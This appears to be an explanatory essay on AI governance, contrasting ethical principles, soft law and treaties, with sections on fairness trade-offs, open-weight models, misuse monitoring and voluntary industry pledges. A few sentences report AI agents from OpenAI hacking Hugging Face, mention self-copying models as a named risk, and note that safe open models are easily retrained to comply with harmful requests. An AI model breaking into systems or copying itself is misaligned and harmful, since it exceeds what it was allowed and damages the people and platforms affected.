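# Ethical AI principles, binding law and the case for international rules on dangerous AI

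## What separates an ethical principle from a legal rule

Governments, companies and international bodies have published many documents on how artificial intelligence (AI) should behave. Most set out ethical principles, which are general statements of values such as fairness or human control. These principles do not by themselves specify who must do what. Some documents go further and are soft law, meaning written commitments that states or companies adopt without legal obligation, such as recommendations, declarations and codes of conduct. Hard law consists of binding and usually precise rules, applied by a body with authority over the parties. Its main form between countries is the treaty, a written agreement that binds consenting states under international law.

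There is little disagreement about the content of the principles. The legal scholar Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, found variations on the same six themes in virtually every document written since 2018: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. None seems controversial to him. He also points out that the drafters put far less effort into working out what the six mean in practice, and that several add little to existing law. Calls for accountability, non-discrimination and privacy mostly amount to asking AI developers and users to obey laws that most countries already have. Only transparency and human control could restrict AI beyond existing law.

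A good ethical argument for a rule does not make the rule law. Sartor (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, gives the example of AI-targeted advertising that is unethical but not aggressive or misleading enough to break consumer protection law. An act can also be illegal without being unethical. The Australian statute that implements the international ban on chemical weapons made it an offence to produce certain chemicals except as a permit allows (Australian Government, 1994). A chemist who makes a small batch of one without a permit and hurts nobody has still broken the law. One reason for such rules is that an inspector can check a permit much more easily than an intention.

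Not every ethical duty should become a legal one. Sartor argues that enforcing them all would bring "persistent extreme interference in individual autonomy" and, because people disagree about ethics, endless conflict. He thinks an online platform may well have a moral duty to counter all hate speech, but that its legal duty should cover only extreme cases likely to cause serious harm, because heavy penalties could also damage free speech. So the nearly universal wish for fair or safe AI is not enough to justify a treaty. There must also be some reason to think that goodwill, public pressure and existing law will fall short.

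### Three measures of legal force

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out the standard way to compare international commitments. It treats "legalization" as a matter of degree and measures it along three dimensions that can vary independently.

Obligation is the extent to which a commitment legally binds the actors who make it. A state that breaks a binding commitment and causes injury owes reparation, and the injured state may respond with proportionate measures, such as withdrawing a trade concession. In their dispute, each state has to argue from the text and purpose of the rule and can't simply appeal to its interests or power. If a document is non-binding, states can only complain and apply political pressure. A commitment can also fall between these two extremes. Under the United Nations climate convention, for example, parties must act to limit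 emissions, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances.

Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" is not. A vague rule can still be stricter than a precise one, since a cautious driver might slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a numerical limit. Within a country, vague rules can work well because courts clarify them case by case. Between countries there is often no such court, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. Vagueness is therefore a bigger problem in a treaty than in a statute.

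The remaining measure is delegation, which is how much authority the parties give others to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. At the lowest level, states only bargain with one another. Mediation and then binding arbitration involve more delegation, and courts with binding judgments involve the most. Administrative bodies also range from a forum for talks to an agency that can issue and enforce regulations.

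On this account, hard law scores high on all three measures, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the wide range of combinations that score lower. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. The arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise, but gave little authority to any third party.

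By design, the scale measures neither how demanding a rule is nor whether anyone complies with it. A mere declaration could therefore have exactly the same content as a treaty. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out so that researchers could ask whether legal form affects behaviour, which they could not do if the definition already assumed the answer. Likewise, showing that an AI commitment is soft does not show that it has failed.

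### Three instruments on the scale

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, revised in 2023 and 2024, is widely known as the OECD AI Principles. It contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They take up about two pages and use "should" throughout. The safety principle, for example, says that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing "undue harm". It doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate or how much harm is undue. The OECD describes its recommendations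 as not legally binding, but as expressing a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best. The OECD can also issue a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, but in 2019 its ministers chose a Recommendation.

Four years later the leaders of the G7 (2023), a group of seven large advanced economies, welcomed the group's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which is meant for developers of the most capable systems. It is more specific than the OECD text. Its eleven actions include testing before release, public reporting on what a system can and cannot do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Under the code, developers should test for risks that include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking,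 and models that copy themselves. But the code sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. The G7 governments describe it as "voluntary guidance", for use while they work out more enduring regulation.

Companies can report publicly on how they follow the code. The OECD (2026), which runs the reporting scheme, launched a simplified version in May 2026 and announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to take part. By late November its public list had 35 reports for 2026, including those from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a preparatory school in Korea. The OECD publishes the reports in full without reviewing or verifying them, and a report is not a certification that the company complies with the code. On the scale, the scheme therefore provides publicity but involves hardly any delegation.

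The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is a very different sort of document. In its first article, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons. Annexes list the chemicals concerned, and the one on verification runs to more than 80 pages, about twice the length of the treaty's main articles. States must declare facilities that handle more than set amounts of particular chemicals. India's authority for the treaty, the NACWC, explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that inspectors then check the declarations on site and answer to the OPCW, not to their home governments. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection". The inspected state must give access to establish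 the relevant facts, but according to the text of Article IX published by the U.S. government, it may protect sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to the treaty.

The table applies the measures of Abbott and colleagues to these three instruments, which they did not rate themselves.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Low: a political commitment by governments | Low: broad aims, with "as appropriate" throughout | Low: a committee reports to the OECD's Council |
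| G7 Hiroshima code | Low: voluntary guidance for developers | Low to moderate: eleven actions and named risks, but no thresholds | Low: self-reports that nobody verifies |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | High: a treaty with an unconditional ban | High: lists of chemicals and amounts | Moderate to high: a standing organisation with its own inspectors |

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. Representatives of states first negotiate a draft, then adopt it as the final text. At an international conference, adoption requires a two-thirds vote unless they agree on a different rule. Some forums work by consensus instead, which lets a single state block the text.

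States then sign the treaty. Signing can be enough to bind a state if the treaty provides for it, but major treaties usually also require ratification, the formal act by which a state that has signed agrees to be bound. The gap gives governments time to obtain whatever approval their constitutions require, often from a legislature. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that a state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

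Even ratification does not bind a state until the treaty enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for this, often a certain number of ratifications. If it sets none, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. This can take years. The Vienna Convention itself was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their national law to justify a failure to do so.

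States commonly limit their commitment to a treaty through reservations or withdrawal. A reservation is a statement, made when signing or ratifying, that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. A treaty may forbid reservations, and a state may never make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state can also withdraw on the terms the treaty sets. Most arms-control agreements let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". As Abbott and colleagues note, the state invoking this clause judges whether it applies. A state can therefore usually leave a binding weapons treaty by its own decision.

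Breaking a treaty also has consequences. Under some treaties, a serious violation by one party radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since each country disarms on the understanding that its rivals will too. If one party seriously violates such a treaty, any other party may suspend it with respect to itself under the United Nations' Vienna Convention.

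### States that stay out, and companies

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, because states are considered equal and sovereign, with no legislature above them that could outvote a minority. There are narrow exceptions. An outside state can accept an obligation in writing, and a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, which is roughly a general practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required. For AI, the general rule matters most, because if fifty countries ratified a ban on some kind of system, another country with the chips and engineers could lawfully keep building it.

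Companies develop most of the leading AI systems, but they are not parties to treaties between states. International tribunals have convicted individual people of crimes such as genocide, but a treaty that regulates an industry, such as the chemical weapons ban, normally depends on each state to pass its own laws. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a London group that helps governments put treaties into effect, sets out what a state must do after joining the ban: adopt the necessary measures, especially criminal legislation, and regulate activities on its territory that involve toxic chemicals. One result is the permit offence in the Australian Government's statute, which allows Australian courts to enforce the country's treaty commitments against chemical firms. The statute also provides for international inspections and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring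 equipment or submit false documents.

The G7 addressed the Hiroshima code directly to developers, without going through national law. This was easy to do because the code imposes no legal obligation on them.

### The question for AI

Some binding law on AI exists, including the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention. But no treaty like the chemical weapons ban, with its declarations and inspectors, covers the most dangerous AI, meaning AI whose use, abilities or behaviour could cause severe harm across borders. Chesterman wrote in 2023 that if general AI really threatened humanity's existence, that could justify a ban on research like the restrictions on chemical and biological weapons. No major jurisdiction had imposed one, he wrote, because the threat did not seem immediate and governments feared that a ban would only drive the research elsewhere.

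Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, found that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements even though hard law has real advantages. Soft forms are common where states disagree about the norms or closely guard their freedom of action. Soft arrangements can also become harder over time. The 1985 treaty to protect the ozone layer was binding but consisted mostly of general exhortations, and two years later the parties added detailed, binding rules in the Montreal Protocol.

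Almost everyone endorses the principles, yet there is very little binding international law on the AI that could do the most damage. This may be because the principles conflict when someone tries to apply them, because states do not trust each other to comply, or because many states do not believe the danger is real. A separate question is whether there should be more such law.

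## Why agreed principles conflict when they are applied

Agreement on AI principles was already broad by 2019. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines, including 19 written by private companies and 18 by government agencies. Most (88%) had come out after 2016. The researchers grouped the contents into eleven principles. None appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). According to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 guidelines in 2023 and found 17 principles, with a similar top five.

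Much of this agreement was only on wording. Jobin and colleagues found that the drafters differed over what each principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to put it into practice. On transparency, some wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or its use of data. Few documents defined responsibility. Different drafters assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or "industry", and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

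The guidelines left it unclear which principles should come first, how to resolve conflicts between them, and who should enforce the result. Jobin and colleagues describe two conflicts. Developers who want to remove bias from a system need larger and more diverse datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data. Also, some drafters wanted to avoid harm regardless of the benefits, while others wanted to weigh risks against benefits. The second disagreement matters a great deal for dangerous AI because campaigners for "red lines" want some limits that no benefit can override.

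It is also unclear how deep the consensus goes. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) says that many groups may have reached it independently, or may have read the same papers and built on one another's work. It also points out that almost anyone can endorse AI for "the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to very little. Some companies have made a much more specific pledge not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. That pledge can guide decisions, and outsiders can hold the companies to it, but it also has many opponents.

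### True, practical and false dilemmas

Whittlestone and colleagues use the word "tension" for any case where realising one important value appears to require giving up another. One of their examples comes from a UK House of Lords committee, which called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors, but nobody can fully explain their results. A hospital that strictly followed the committee's rule would have to reject these algorithms, and patients might die as a result.

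A longer report from the same group, the Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, divides tensions into three kinds. In a true dilemma, the act that serves one value damages the other. The report's example is Antigone, who in the Greek tragedy cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. In a dilemma in practice, the conflict comes from the current state of technology or from a shortage of time and money. For example, accuracy can conflict with explainability because the most accurate models tend to be complex, but researchers have begun to find methods that make models easier to understand without losing accuracy. In a false dilemma, another option avoids the sacrifice. For example, a company may claim that it has to sacrifice privacy when it has never properly studied the alternatives.

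Whether a dilemma is practical or false often depends on whether the decision can wait. A hospital with dying patients may have to choose today between an accurate model and an explainable one, while a firm that could spend another year on research before launching its product does not have to choose yet.

The remedy depends on the kind of tension. In a true dilemma, somebody has to choose, and Whittlestone and colleagues regard this as a political process that needs wide public involvement. They accept cost-benefit analysis as one input but warn that value judgements are often hidden in its numbers. In a practical dilemma, research may help, although postponing a useful technology also does harm. A legislator who confuses the two will write a bad rule, either by fixing today's technical limits in law as if they were permanent or by promising the public a technical solution that engineers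 cannot deliver because the dilemma is a true one.

### A conflict within fairness

One true dilemma lies within fairness itself, and it takes only arithmetic to show it. Suppose a court uses a tool that labels each defendant as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Four quantities describe its performance within a group of people:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
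- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the four in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

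The equation follows from counting the tool's high-risk labels. It correctly labels a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group as high risk, and for every correct label it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two terms gives the share of the group wrongly labeled high risk. Dividing that share by 1 − p, the share of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, so it works equally well in both by two of these measures.

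| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A defender of the tool can call it fair because its high-risk label is right 80% of the time in both groups. A critic can call it unfair because, among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get the label as those in group B. Both are right about the facts, and both are using an ordinary meaning of fairness.

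Adjusting the tool to equalise the false positive rates would create a different disparity between the groups. The court could bring group A's rate down to 5% by labelling far fewer of its members high risk. If 80% of those labels were still correct, the tool would miss 80% of group A's reoffenders instead of 20%. Alternatively, the court could label more people in group B high risk until the false positive rate there also reached 20%. If the tool still identified 80% of reoffenders, only half of the high-risk labels in group B would be correct.

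People had this argument about a real tool called COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that differ, she showed, a tool with equally reliable labels must have unequal error rates of one kind or the other. (Tools like this in fact predict new arrests, so differences in policing could account for part of the gap in base rates.)

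Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for numerical scores. They set three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of reoffending in each group, reoffenders should receive the same average score in each group, and so should non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if prediction is perfect. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so human judges face the same limit as an algorithm.

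Later researchers have argued that the conflict is milder in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models come close to meeting several criteria at once if small differences between groups are acceptable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets which suggest that the theory often overstates the trade-off. The conflict is also smaller when base rates are closer together. In the example above, base rates of 51% and 39% would give false positive rates of about 21% and 13%, a gap of about 8 percentage points instead of 15. Base rates can also change when people adjust their behaviour in response to the rule, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that the two meanings of fairness can then be compatible. Somebody still has to decide how large a remaining gap is acceptable.

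The right measure also depends on what the label is used for. Chouldechova notes that if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates directly harm people who would not have reoffended. If the label brings extra support, as it does with some tools, it is more like a benefit. When a law requires only that AI be fair, a judge still has to decide which measure to apply. A more precise law could specify the measure, but its drafters would have to choose one.

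A government can also decline to use such a tool. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes how Amsterdam set out in 2021 to build an ethical algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. The city found bias in testing and revised the system. It then found other biases in a live pilot, including one against women, and scrapped the system.

### Open weights and misuse

The tensions that bear on dangerous AI have the same structure, though they don't come with a proof. The most public of them concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a dispute over GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The American developer Anthropic argued that the model poses a major cyberattack risk because it is free to download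 and modify. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own.

If governments restrict open weights, researchers and businesses lose models that they can run on their own machines, adapt to their needs and use at lower cost. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says organisations choose such models for cost, data privacy and control. The loss is also political. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in the MIT Technology Review article, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

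Developers who publish a model openly give up control over how it is used. A company that runs a closed model can screen requests and shut down accounts, but a downloaded copy has no such filters and nobody can revoke access to it. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Writing for the United Nations' disarmament research institute in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, Lopez Conte (2026) sees a growing risk that such models will spread among malicious groups, and finds that policy has not kept pace. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. No such attack has happened, so these judgements can't establish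 how likely one is.

Part of this tension is practical, since publishing weights would be less dangerous if someone invented safeguards that survived retraining. But part of it looks like a true dilemma, because the freedom to change a model in any way includes the freedom to change it for the worse. Publishing a dangerous model is also harder to correct than withholding a safe one, because a developer can release withheld weights later but can't recall published ones. This is a reason for caution with the most capable models, though it has little bearing on the many weaker ones.

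One country's caution may achieve little. *Media Monitor* reports that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open models. If American developers withheld their weights, people elsewhere could still download a Chinese model with similar abilities soon afterwards.

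### Monitoring and privacy

Developers of closed models limit misuse partly by monitoring how people use them. Anthropic, for example, has automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons. Monitoring gives a company one of its few chances to notice an attack while someone is still preparing it, but it also means examining the messages of everyone who uses the service, including people who ask about an illness or a legal problem.

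Monitoring affects more harmless users than it first appears to, because dangerous users are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 is trying to build a weapon, and that a monitor catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would catch 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flagged person in a hundred would be dangerous. The company could raise the threshold to flag fewer harmless users, but it would then miss more dangerous ones.

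Counting how many documents mention each principle doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. More documents in the 2019 survey mentioned avoiding harm than mentioned privacy, but many of them counted a violation of privacy as a harm, so the principle of avoiding harm can be used to argue both for and against monitoring.

Views of privacy also vary between traditions. The Nuffield Foundation report observes that modern Western ethics tends to treat individual privacy as good in itself, while Confucian thought has traditionally given it less attention and put more weight on the collective good. It also warns against assuming that everyone in a culture thinks alike. For an international rule, the harder problem may be who sees the flagged conversations. A government that imprisons its critics could also use a system built to find weapon makers to look for dissidents.

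Better technology could reduce this conflict considerably. A more accurate monitor would flag fewer harmless people, and strict limits on who may read flagged messages would protect those it still flagged. Some loss of privacy would remain, because a system cannot screen a message without processing it. Heavy monitoring may also drive people, including some it was meant to catch, to open-weight models, since privacy is one of their attractions.

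### Equal access and the spread of risky abilities

Some of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read treat fair access to AI and its benefits as part of justice. Limits on dangerous AI can make access less fair, because most countries have no companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and depend on what others sell or publish. These countries also had little part in writing the principles. American and British organisations produced more than a third of the guidelines, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies.

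If the leading countries restrict the most capable models, poorer countries lose cheap tools that they could run and adapt themselves, and must rely on foreign companies that could cut them off. If they don't, more people everywhere gain abilities that some will misuse, and the victims may well live in countries with weak defences. The means of control make the choice harder. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, but the chips that could train a dangerous model could also run one that reads X-rays, so restricting them may deprive a country of both.

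Developers could avoid this dilemma if they could remove a model's dangerous abilities and leave the rest intact. That may be possible for some abilities, but not for others, such as finding software flaws, which takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair them or exploit them.

Another option is for a developer to keep the weights of a frontier model but let hospitals and schools in a poorer country use it on the developer's servers, with monitoring. Whether this counts as equal access depends on the purpose of equality. A reliable service may be enough if the purpose is better medical care, but it isn't enough if the purpose is independence from foreign companies and governments, since the developer still decides who may use the model and for what.

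### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Agreement is still possible, because people often support the same rule for different reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, recommending such agreements where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. They credit these agreements with making possible the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies could accept.

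Stix and Maas were writing about researchers, some of whom worry mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about catastrophes from more advanced systems. Both groups could support rules on military AI or disinformation without settling which danger matters more. The idea seems to extend to governments, at least for some rules. In its code of conduct, for example, the G7 asks developers to protect model weights against theft. A company may want this to guard its trade secrets, a government to keep the weights from a rival, and a safety researcher to keep them from terrorists. They can support the rule without agreeing on the reason for it, because the same security measures serve all three purposes in almost every case.

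Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits. It is also a stopgap, and adopting it too early may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They think the worst kind is a careless agreement on a vague principle instead of a concrete policy, because it hides the disagreement and still gives nobody clear instructions.

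Two states might sign a treaty banning weapons that kill people without human control, but for different reasons. One expects machines to mistake civilians for soldiers. The other believes that a human being must take responsibility for a decision to kill. Chesterman gives this second reason, and he adds that the ban is hard to defend by its results, since machines may eventually obey the law of war better than people do. Both states want the same thing as long as the machines are unreliable.

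Suppose two states sign a treaty that requires weapons to be under adequate human control. A manufacturer then produces a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. An operator sees each target on a screen and has five seconds to stop the attack. The first state concludes from the error rate that the weapon is under adequate human control. The second considers whether anyone really decided to kill, and concludes that it is not. They can't settle this by appealing to the treaty's purpose, because they never agreed on one. Without a court that both accept, each will probably act on its own reading.

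The drafters could have dealt with this in advance by requiring that an operator approve every attack and have a minimum time to consider it. But then the disagreement would have come up during the negotiations, and the first state might have refused to accept a delay that made its weapons less effective. Or the two states could have signed the general ban and let an outside body decide hard cases, but each would have had to accept in advance that it might lose.

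## What voluntary principles achieve and where they fail

AI guidelines closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, which ask doctors to help their patients, avoid harming them, respect their choices and treat them fairly. Those principles have clearly influenced how doctors behave, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance is misleading. In his view, principles work in medicine, as far as they do, because the profession also has common aims, a long tradition, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal accountability. AI development had none of these in 2019, and only some of that has changed since.

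### What medicine has and AI development lacked

A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the law reinforces this shared aim by giving the doctor a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient, and its system may affect people who never chose it, such as a defendant whom a court scores for risk. The developer's managers owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit, even though hospitals have budgets and private companies develop many new treatments. He says that no comparable framework covers AI as a whole.

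This difference still holds in 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The same article cites a New York Times report of such a conflict at OpenAI, where staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company reportedly ignored the concerns, and its executives pressed for faster testing.

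Medicine's ethical tradition dates to the Hippocratic Oath, but many of its more specific rules came after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI had no such history in 2019. Its developers came from many disciplines, and Mittelstadt found the ethical codes of the main computing societies short and theoretical.

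The field may now be going through its own formative failures. After the hacking incidents, six leading companies promised in writing to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems, which is much more specific than a promise of "safe AI". But a document signed by a few executives does not create a profession whose members would refuse, out of training and habit, to release an unsafe system. Professional tradition has limits even in medicine, where the Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code.

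Doctors usually follow hospital policies and earlier cases rather than reasoning directly from principles. Ethics committees and professional boards have tested and revised both over decades. Every step from a principle to a working rule needs its own justification, so wide support for "fairness" does not justify any one of the conflicting measures that Chouldechova compared. Researchers had developed methods for building values into software, but mostly tried them in universities, without the pressure to ship a product.

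Leading developers now routinely test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, but no equally accepted test exists for fairness or respect for dignity. Tests also take time and money, and the reported events at OpenAI suggest that a company can have a testing method and still apply it badly when it is in a hurry.

Legal accountability has changed the most. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can withdraw the doctor's licence. In 2019 the most that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest computing societies, could do was expel a member, who could keep writing software. Developers still need no licence, but their employers face growing legal risk. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and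 unpredictable legal claims". Anthropic also noted that it is unclear which laws apply to harm done by its chatbots.

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises a related problem: without a recognised profession, it is unclear on whom a government could impose duties. For frontier AI the answer is now fairly simple, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. Placing duties on those companies fits Mittelstadt's advice to worry less about the ethics of individual developers and more about the organisations that employ them. It helps much less with open-weight models, which thousands of people can modify.

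Mittelstadt wanted independent audits, clear requirements for documenting models and data, and possibly licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition. He did not conclude that principles are useless.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for adopting principles to look responsible and delay regulation. Mittelstadt found this criticism of industry principles "difficult to dismiss". Signing a vague code costs a company nothing, immediately improves its reputation, and gives politicians a reason not to pass a law.

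The charge combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect. Motive is hard to establish from outside. Internal documents would be the best evidence, and lobbying records the next best. If a company promised audits in public while lobbying against a law that required the same audits, the charge would look strong, although the company might have objected to some other part of the law. Evidence against the charge would be a company acting against its commercial interests, such as by delaying a profitable release, publishing an unfavourable audit or supporting a law that made its own promise binding.

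Whether voluntary pledges delayed regulation depends on whether a law would have passed without them. The companies' motives don't settle the question, because a sincere company could delay regulation by making politicians feel that the problem was under control, and a cynical one could try to delay it and fail.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 gives some support to both sides. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary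 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donations show an interest in political influence, but not what the donors wanted from AI policy.

However, it is hard to argue that the accord stopped a law that was about to pass, because Trump already opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. It more plausibly made inaction politically easier. Some signatories have also asked for more restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has publicly called for slower frontier development and says that AI carries "very real risks". A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to alarm the public about its own products, though a leading developer might gain if everyone had to slow down. The evidence on motive is mixed, and motives probably differ between companies.

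### Whether codes and pledges change behaviour

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether written principles influence people's decisions. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, said how they would respond to eleven short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision. The researchers explicitly told some of them to consider the ACM's code of ethics, and compared their answers with those of a control group. They observed no effect from the code.

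The experiment's null result with 168 people doesn't rule out a small effect. Reading a code once is also a very light intervention, and the participants had nothing at stake. In a real company, a developer with a deadline might ignore the code, but one who wanted to refuse an order might find it useful to cite.

The researchers did find that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research. The sample was very small, and the stories may not have caused the difference, since people who follow them may already care more about ethics. But the finding fits the history of medicine, where scandals prompted much of the reform.

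Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of professional behaviour which found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. The mere existence of a code made no discernible difference, so McNamara and his colleagues tested a code in the form least likely to work. A company can enforce its own rules without the state by disciplining employees who break them, but it cannot credibly discipline itself when its leadership decides to break them.

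The best evidence on company-wide pledges concerns the voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and rated each company on public evidence of its actions. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all with at least 60%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI.

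These scores show that some companies did much of what they had promised, but not that the promises were the reason. The study has no comparison group, and a frontier developer might have tested its models and protected its weights anyway. The ratings relied on public information, so a company could score badly because it kept good practices private, or score well for a published policy it didn't follow. The commitments were often vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them.

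Two years after the pledges, outsiders still could not tell how far the companies had kept them. The researchers blame a design flaw, the lack of any system for monitoring the commitments or informing the public. This can be fixed without legislation. White House commitments from 2024 on image-based sexual abuse already had some of the features the researchers recommend.

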